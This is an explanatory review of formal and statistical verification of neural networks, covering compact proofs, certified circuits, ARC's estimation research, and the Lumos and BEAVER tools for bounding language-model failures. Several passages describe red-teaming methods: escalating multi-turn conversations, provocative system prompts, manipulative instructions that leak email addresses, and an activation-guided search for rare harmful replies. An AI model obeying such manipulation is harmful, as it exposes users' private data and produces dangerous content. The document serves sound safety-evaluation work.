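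For example, if 64 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.8, but a proof has to allow for 6.4. If this happens at three successive steps, the allowance is about 500 times too large. Interval bounds grow too wide in deep networks for the same reason. Multiplying out the matrices would remove the problem, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

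Compact proofs have so far been limited to small networks. The original experiments included 604 more models trained on sequences of other lengths. A follow-up listed by the research training programme MATS studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two elements of a finite group, as in adding hours on a clock face. Gross and colleagues leave larger transformers, which also contain ordinary neuron layers, to future work.

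### Certified circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to check the explanation itself. The explanations are circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly account for its behaviour on some task. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to fixed values, such as zero, and comparing its outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. Agreement on those samples doesn't guarantee agreement on slightly different inputs.

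To certify a circuit over a whole input region, Hadad and colleagues place the full network and the circuit side by side, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. Their algorithm starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

They compared this with the same search using samples instead of proofs. A component is a neuron for MNIST and a convolutional filter for the other datasets.

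| Dataset | Components, sampling | Share that stay within δ everywhere | Components, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The search with samples took under a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits never fail there and are only slightly larger.

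Fixing the other neurons at zero is also questionable, since they may never all be zero in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify that the circuit keeps its output when the other neurons take any values they could reach over an input region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits they found by setting the other neurons to zero or to average values passed this test.

A circuit that can't lose any single component may still be larger than necessary. Suppose a network computes x₂ by combining x₂, x₁ and x₁ with "exclusive or". Removing either copy of x₁ changes the answer, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search avoids this problem if enlarging a valid circuit always leaves it valid. They give conditions on the input region and the allowed neuron values that guarantee this property. They can also compute a lower limit on the size of the smallest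 valid circuit, and some of the circuits they found were that small.

These certificates do not make verification shorter, because the verifier has to analyse the full network and the circuit together, once for every attempted removal. They could save work later, since any property that the circuit satisfies with a margin of δ also holds for the full network in the certified region. But the certificates cover only regions around particular images, and the networks are small benchmark models.

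*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead certifies that the search for a circuit would return the same one after a limited number of changes to the example dataset. Despite the paper's name, this does not show that the circuit matches the network on new inputs.

### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work by Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network might interact. Mathematicians often cannot prove that there is no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it to be true.

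ARC proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. These give a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, so the guess can change when someone finds more. For the network that picks the largest number, ARC produced an estimate that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms rather than bounding them. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

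Without a proof, ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Its answer, *surprise accounting*, measures in bits how much remains unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

The first term counts the arbitrary facts that the explanation relies on, so it is analogous to the length of a proof. The second term is larger when the explanation makes the behaviour seem less likely, so it corresponds to the looseness of a bound.

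ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true 3/4 of the time on random inputs | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
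| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation proves that one of the two halves is always true, because the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. The second explanation proves nothing, but it removes more than half of the surprise. ARC hopes to use gradient descent to search for low-surprise explanations during training.

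### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete test, the *matching sampling principle*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out this conjecture about estimating a network's average output. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture is that an estimator that works from the network's structure can always do at least as well in about the same time, if it receives a suitable explanation no longer than the weights. The estimator must handle randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

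Such an estimator must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs are tested and all give 1, and the known structure suggests an average of 0, the estimated average should be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1.

The potential gain is greatest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows what the conditions are and that they are independent can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

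*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved the goal for wide, fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method describes each layer by its neurons' means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, and calculates these from the previous layer's. The higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the neurons' distribution is from normal.

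The toy network shows how such an estimate can err. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, y2 has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 1.17. Treating y2 as normal puts the probability that it exceeds 3 at 5.4%. Correcting for skewness with the third cumulant gives 8.8%, which is closer to the true value of 7.9%. Neither estimate is a bound, and the calculation doesn't show whether either is too low or too high.

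For networks of a fixed depth with n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activations, but their experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. It also estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no such event.

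The method works less well on deep networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised the code. More importantly, it doesn't work for trained networks, since training can make particular higher-order cumulants important. ARC wants to record which ones matter as training proceeds, but does not yet know how.

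*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest for better estimators that ARC opened in May 2026. Any method was allowed, but ARC expected the best ones to avoid sampling. Phase 1 used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, found that refined forms of sampling led the published entries and ruled out cumulant methods as competitors. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team reports that its analytic estimator lost to plain sampling and that its improved sampler scored 23 times better than the analytic estimator.

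These results show that the known estimator fails on deep networks, but they don't refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a good enough estimator exists. Phase 2, whose submission deadline was 17 October 2026, uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. These networks should suit cumulant methods better, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that the methods' error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is eight times smaller here.

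### Certainty or scale

The best reason to prefer proofs is that they cannot be wrong about the network, given the stated model. If someone has hidden a backdoor in the weights, a proof based on an incomplete explanation still gives a true bound, though a weak one, whereas an estimate that assumes there is no further structure could be far too low. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that such estimates can perform terribly when their assumptions fail. It also notes that an adversary might scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the finished network could reveal the structure, which is one reason ARC wants to watch the training.

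The best reason to prefer estimates to proofs is that the errors in a large network may mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the case in which they all add up. A bound proved for a large model could therefore be correct but too loose to be useful, even where an estimate could still be informative.

ARC's approach depends on finding explanations using not much more compute than it took to train the network. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts the chance of this below one half, and gives ARc about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. Random sampling therefore remains the practical way to estimate a violation probability for trained networks too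 large for useful proofs.

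## Language models: Lumos and BEAVER

Nobody can prove anything useful about how a large language model behaves on all inputs, so most guarantees come from sampling. But a language model computes how likely it is to write each possible reply. BEAVER, a verifier released in December 2025, uses these probabilities to compute sound bounds for a single prompt. Lumos, a probabilistic programming language released the same month, lets users specify which prompts to test.

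A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In each forward pass, the model reads the prompt and the reply so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the reply and runs the model again.

### Why bounds become useless in a large transformer

To bound a single forward pass over a set of similar prompts, a verifier has to handle attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the prompt. In an ordinary layer, one number in each pair is a fixed weight. The score that determines how much one token draws on another is a sum of these attention products. If there are 64 products, each of two numbers known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then their sum, divided by 8 (the square root of 64, as is usual in transformers), lies between 6.5 and 9.7. The network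 then applies the exponential function to the score, so a 10% uncertainty in the original numbers becomes a factor of about 25 between the smallest and largest possible results.

Attention next rescales the results into weights that add up to 1, but a list of intervals doesn't include this constraint. For two tokens with scores between −2 and 2, each weight lies between 0.018 and 0.982. If both tokens carry the value 10, their weighted average must be 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.36 to 19.6.

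The affine layers widen the ranges further, for the same reason as in certified training. With 4,096 inputs and weights of 1/64 or −1/64, each layer multiplies the interval widths by 64, and large models have dozens of layers. Linear bounds remove some of the excess width, but each layer still adds to it.

Singh and colleagues report bounding methods for networks of up to about a million neurons, and the transformer that Xu and colleagues verified only classified the sentiment of sentences. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that verifiers lose so much precision on larger models that the results are inconclusive. Verifiers also need the weights, which the developers of closed models don't release.

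Even tight bounds on one forward pass would cover only the first token of a reply. The software adds each token it samples to the model's input, so the next pass depends on which token it sampled, and the number of possible replies multiplies with every token.

### A conversation as a probabilistic program

Sampling avoids these problems because it requires only prompts and replies. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for programs that draw a random prompt, send it to a model and judge the reply. Earlier certificates of this kind came from separate scripts that each mixed the specification with the code that ran it. In Lumos, the programmer writes the specification, and the language handles the repeated runs and the statistics.

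Lumos programs build prompts from a graph. Their main example recreates a specification that Wang et al. (2025) had described only as an algorithm, which concerns whether a model stays safe over a conversation of several turns. Each node of the graph is a question that might draw out a harmful reply, and an edge joins two questions with similar meanings. A path through the graph is therefore a conversation that stays on one subject. For three turns, in slightly simplified notation, the program is:

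```
estimateProb 0.05 299 "Clopper-Pearson":
  v1 := sample(all questions)
  v2 := sample(neighbours of v1)
  v3 := sample(neighbours of v2, except v1)
  r1 := model(v1)
  r2 := model(v1 + r1 + v2)
  r3 := model(v1 + r1 + v2 + r2 + v3)
  toEstimate(safe(r1) and safe(r2) and safe(r3))
```

The `sample` statements choose the three questions. The programmer can give each candidate a weight, so that a question with weight 3 comes up three times as often as one with weight 1. Drawing from an empty set is an error, so a path must be able to continue from every question in the graph.

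The next three lines run the conversation, and the plus sign joins pieces of text. Each prompt contains the conversation so far, as in an ordinary chat. The function `safe` is the *judge*, an external program that labels a reply as safe or unsafe. Each run of the program produces one true or false value, which `toEstimate` passes back to `estimateProb`. The first line specifies 299 runs and an error probability of 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

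Lumos has no observe statement, but a program can restrict the set from which it samples, as the line for `v3` does. A program can also choose later questions based on earlier replies. One variant, which requires only a small change to the program, moves to a question closer to a harmful goal if the model complied with the last one, and to one further away if the model refused.

The certificate is valid only if the runs are independent and all follow the same distribution. Lumos starts every run from the same state and advances the random number generator separately for each, but it can't enforce independence in outside software. The certificate would be invalid if a judge stored earlier replies or a company updated its model during the test.

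### The Clopper-Pearson interval

`estimateProb` converts the number of safe runs into an interval for the probability p of a safe conversation. If k of n runs are safe and the error probability is α, the ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval satisfy two equations:

- P(k or more safe runs, if p is the lower end) = α/2
- P(k or fewer safe runs, if p is the upper end) = α/2

The interval's upper end is 1 when every run is safe, and its lower end is 0 when none is. The interval contains the true probability with at least the stated confidence, whatever that probability is.

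If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance that all 299 conversations would be safe is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This calculation is one-sided because it assigns the whole 5% error probability to the upper limit. A two-sided interval assigns only half of the 5% to the upper limit, which becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/299) = 1.2%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 368 safe conversations. A single failure among the 299 would raise the two-sided limit to about 1.85%.

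The interval doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the method works on any language model. But showing that failures are very rare takes very many runs, and the tester has to fix that number in advance, unlike with VeriFair's adaptive bound.

### Two models in a driving simulator

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test how two vision-language models answer questions about images of traffic scenes. The graph's nodes are parts of a scene, such as the car, a road barrier and the weather. Each program samples a scene from the graph and passes it to Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes, which uses a simulator to produce an image. The model then answers one question about the image, and the judge compares the answer with the sampled scene.

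The table shows the 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer:

| Question | Correct answer | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | always yes | Llava | 89% to 96% | 50% to 62% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 78% to 88% | 3% to 10% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | yes if there is a barrier | Llava | 19% to 30% | 58% to 71% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 49% to 61% | 79% to 90% |
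| Does a building block the route? | always no | Llava | 58% to 73% | 48% to 63% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 76% to 88% | 81% to 91% |

The summary of a talk on Lumos in the programme of PLDI (2026), a conference on programming languages, emphasises Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in rain and describes the answers as "incorrect and unsafe". They were incorrect, but every turn in this test was clear, so the model's mistake was to advise against turns it could have made. In the example Chaudhary and colleagues show, it gave poor visibility as the reason. Llava's answers about stopping are more worrying, because at most 30% were correct in clear weather, and in one case the model said the road was clear when there was a barrier straight ahead.

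The questions also limit what the scores mean. A model that always answers "yes" would get a perfect score on right turns without using the image. The score for stopping combines missed barriers with unnecessary stops, although the first can cause a crash and the second usually causes only a delay.

The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately. If the twelve tests are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value could be as high as 46%. The drop from at least 78% to at most 10% is far too large for such a miss to explain. Chaudhary and colleagues state that they used 200 samples per test, but their reported accuracy of 83.2% for Qwen2-VL in clear weather is impossible with 200 samples. It would fit 208 correct answers out of 250, so some tests may have used more samples.

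### What a Lumos certificate covers

As with VeriFair's sketches, the certificate applies only to the distribution the program describes. The driving results cover simulated scenes, not real photographs. In the conversation example, choosing different questions or edges would give a different probability.

The certificate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses a fifth of the unsafe conversations, an upper bound of 1% on the detected failure rate allows a true failure rate of up to 1.25%. If it misses a whole category of harm, the certificate provides no bound for that category. Some judges in the Lumos examples are simple, such as a search for typical refusal phrases, while others are language models. Chaudhary and colleagues treat designing better judges as a separate problem.

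Writing a good specification also takes work, and language models can do part of it. After a few revisions of the descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for all six specifications in the paper. These programs were about half as long as the Python programs it wrote for the same tasks. A shorter program is easier to review, but someone still has to decide whether its distribution resembles how the model being checked is actually used.

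### BEAVER: bounding everything a model might reply

A Lumos run with a yes-or-no judge tests only one reply per prompt, not the others the model could have given. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) fixes the prompt and bounds the probability that the model's reply will be acceptable. An *oracle*, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same reply, determines which replies are acceptable.

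BEAVER runs the model only on specific pieces of text, so it doesn't need interval bounds on the network. The only uncertainty is which token the software will draw, and the model outputs the probability of each token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The possible replies form a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds one token, and a branch ends when the model produces a special end token or the reply reaches a maximum length. BEAVER stores the part of the tree it has explored in a *token trie*, a data structure in which replies with the same beginning share the same path. The leaves of the trie make up the *frontier*. Some are complete replies that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are undecided. If μ(s) is the probability of reaching leaf s, then

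- lower bound = Σ μ(s) over the accepted leaves
- upper bound = 1 − Σ μ(s) over the rejected leaves

As in PV's branch and bound on input boxes, the gap between the bounds is the total probability of whatever is still undecided.

BEAVER always takes the most probable undecided leaf. If the leaf is a complete reply, the oracle judges it. Otherwise BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds a new leaf for every possible next token. It stops when every undecided leaf has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses, or when it has used its allowance of forward passes. The bounds are valid at every step.

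### A reply of two tokens

Suppose that the oracle rejects any reply containing the name "Ann", and that the model's only tokens are "sorry", "Ann" and the end token. Replies have at most two tokens, counting the end token. The model has these probabilities:

| Reply so far | "sorry" | "Ann" | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "sorry" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "Ann" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

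BEAVER proceeds as follows:

| Leaf | Probability | Action | Bounds on an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | forward pass | 0 to 1 |
| "sorry" | 0.7 | forward pass | 0 to 1 |
| "sorry", end | 0.56 | accept | 0.56 to 1 |
| "Ann" | 0.2 | forward pass | 0.56 to 1 |
| "Ann", end | 0.18 | reject | 0.56 to 0.82 |
| end | 0.1 | accept | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| "sorry sorry" | 0.07 | accept | 0.73 to 0.82 |
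| "sorry Ann" | 0.07 | reject | 0.73 to 0.75 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, BEAVER stops here. The two remaining replies begin with "Ann" and have a probability of 0.01 each. Rejecting them too would give the exact answer, 0.73.

The third forward pass was unnecessary, because a reply that begins with "Ann" will contain the name however it continues. A constraint is *prefix-closed* if no later token can fix a violation. "The reply contains no name from this list" is prefix-closed, but "the reply is a complete program" is not, since an unfinished program may become complete. When a constraint is prefix-closed, BEAVER can reject an unfinished reply that violates it, along with all the reply's continuations. The Lumos paper describes prefix-closure as a requirement for using BEAVER. In BEAVER's newest version, prefix-closure only saves time, and the oracle can be any deterministic check on complete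 replies.

### Why BEAVER takes the most probable leaf first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. An unfinished reply with a probability above ε has to be expanded, or it would still be undecided. Adding tokens never makes a reply more probable, so every shorter reply on the path to it is also above ε. BEAVER expands exactly these replies.

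If ε is fixed, the number of passes can't grow exponentially with the length of the reply. At each length, at most 1/ε beginnings can have a probability above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. The larger problem is that long replies have very low probabilities. If each token has a typical probability of 0.8, a reply of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.8³², or about 0.0008. That is below the tolerance of 0.001 in the longer tests, so BEAVER could stop without judging the reply. At 500 tokens, the reply's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, and nearly all of the total probability would remain undecided.

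BEAVER can reject unsafe replies early, because once a beginning is unsafe, all its continuations count as unsafe too. Proving that a prompt is safe takes longer, because BEAVER can't accept a reply until it is complete, and it has to reach complete replies whose probabilities add up to a high total.

A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, so BEAVER keeps only the most probable ones. In the experiments, it kept tokens until they covered 99% of the probability or numbered 500, whichever came first. It counts the discarded probability as undecided, which keeps the bounds sound but can make them loose. Discarding 1% at each of 32 steps would leave 27% undecided, however long BEAVER ran.

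### Five models on three tasks

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The tasks cover three kinds of harm:

- **Private data.** The prompt gives five names with email addresses from the published emails of the company Enron, followed by a sixth name. The oracle rejects a reply of up to 16 tokens if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses.
- **Insecure code.** The model completes a C or C++ program just before a line that a benchmark marks as insecure. The oracle is a set of rules for detecting insecure patterns.
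- **Toxic text.** The model continues a provocative passage. The oracle is a trained classifier, and it rejects a reply if the toxicity score reaches 0.5 at any point. Checking every beginning makes the constraint prefix-closed, because a polite ending can't cancel an earlier insult.

Replies in the last two tasks could have up to 32 tokens. Each task used 300 prompts, which combined a request with a system prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply was below 0.9 and safe otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER proved risky or safe, and how many it left undecided:

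| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The differences between models depend on the task. Gemma-3-12B had five times as many risky prompts as Qwen3-4B for toxic text, but only slightly more for insecure code. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes. The researchers worked on 32 prompts at once and finished each set of 300 in under 25 minutes, using one graphics processor, or two processors for the largest model.

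The baseline verifier samples complete replies, checks each new one with the oracle and adds up their exact probabilities. Its bounds are also sound, but repeated replies don't tighten them, and every sample requires a full sequence of forward passes. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the baseline did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many risky, again with fewer passes. On the privacy task, where replies are short, the two methods reached similar verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many passes.

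This baseline is a weak comparison for anyone who would accept a statistical certificate. If five sampled replies to a prompt are all toxic, the Clopper-Pearson interval puts the probability of an acceptable reply below 53%, which is low enough to call the prompt risky with 95% confidence. Five replies take at most 160 forward passes, while BEAVER used an average of 595 per prompt for Gemma-3-12B. With the extra passes, BEAVER gives a certain result instead of a statistical one, and it also shows which replies cause the risk and how probable each one is.

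BEAVER's guarantees apply to the exact probabilities that the model outputs at temperature 1. Many services lower the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, or exclude those tokens entirely. BEAVER reads the probabilities from the running model, so it avoids most of the difference between proofs about real numbers and the network as executed, though another machine may round differently and produce slightly different probabilities. The method needs access to these probabilities, so it can only be used on open models or by developers testing their own.

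### Proving that a rare reply is possible

A prompt can be safe by the 0.9 standard and still lead to a harmful reply one time in a million. BEAVER is poorly suited to finding such a reply, because it examines the probable ones first. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree but direct the search towards harmful replies.

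The method first collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model. It runs the tested model on each set, averages the internal activations, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one to get a harmful direction. At each step, the search expands the branch with the highest score. Scores are higher for branches that are more probable and whose activations point more strongly in the harmful direction. When the oracle rejects a branch, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total.

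That total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. The method uses the activations only to choose where to search, so a misleading direction would weaken the bound but couldn't make it wrong. It doesn't produce a sound upper bound, so Nazeri and colleagues give the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, which holds with 95% confidence in their experiments.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked how to make an explosive. At temperature 1, with about 1,000 generated tokens for each method, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and put an upper limit of 5.2% on the probability of one. The search proved a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The two bounds are five orders of magnitude apart, so they give only a very rough estimate of the probability. But the lower bound rules out zero, and it implies that a billion such requests would produce at least 400 harmful replies on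 average. At temperature 0.2, the lower bound fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Here, "harmful" only means that a reply contained at least one of three chemical names, so the oracle would also reject a refusal that mentioned one. Developers can read the replies that were found and train the model against them. In one experiment, a rare token near the start of the reply repeatedly led to a harmful continuation. Ordinary sampling would almost never have revealed this.

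Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this search and gave it the same allowance per prompt as BEAVER. It proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did, and it can't prove any prompt safe because it doesn't compute an upper bound on the probability of harm. However, their test counted a prompt as risky only if the probability of harm was above 10%, while Nazeri and colleagues designed the search for events that are millions of times rarer.

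### Random prompts, random replies or both

The methods differ in which part of the process they sample and which part they bound:

| Method | Prompt | Reply | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumos with a yes-or-no judge | sampled | one per prompt | statistical |
| BEAVER | fixed | bounded over all replies | sound, on both sides |
| Nazeri and colleagues | fixed | searched for harm | sound lower bound on harm, statistical upper limit |
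| BEAVER on sampled prompts | sampled | bounded for each prompt | statistical over prompts, sound for each one |

Wadhwa and colleagues obtained the last kind of guarantee by treating their 300 prompts as a random sample. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. Their introduction applies this figure to all tasks, but their results for the other two tasks include smaller figures. For insecure code, the lower bound is at least 27% for every model, and for toxic text it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90%.

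Lumos can also call BEAVER from inside a program. Chaudhary and colleagues used this to bound the average probability that a model reveals an email address when a random mixture of manipulative instructions precedes the request. They drew 50 prompts for each of ten specifications. Averaged over the specifications, the bounds were 24% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and 10% to 61% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. These ranges are averages of ten separate 95% intervals, so the 95% confidence doesn't apply to them.

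When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt with the models' default settings, between 94% and 99% of each model's replies did not reveal the address. They attribute the difference to those settings, which make unlikely replies rarer. An ordinary user would see something closer to this lower leak rate, but the higher rate matters for an open model because anyone who downloads the weights can choose the settings.

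Reasoning models add another random step because they write a chain of reasoning before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chains and used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow each one. When the code drafted in the chain was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. Monitoring only the reasoning would miss these cases.

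Separating prompts from replies also reveals differences that an overall failure rate hides. A 1% rate could mean that one prompt in 100 always fails, or that every prompt fails 1% of the time. In the first case, a developer could block the bad prompts, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. In the second case, there are no particular prompts to block, and anyone who repeats a request 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one bad reply. Sampling one reply per prompt gives the same statistics in both cases, but BEAVER's bounds for individual prompts can distinguish them.
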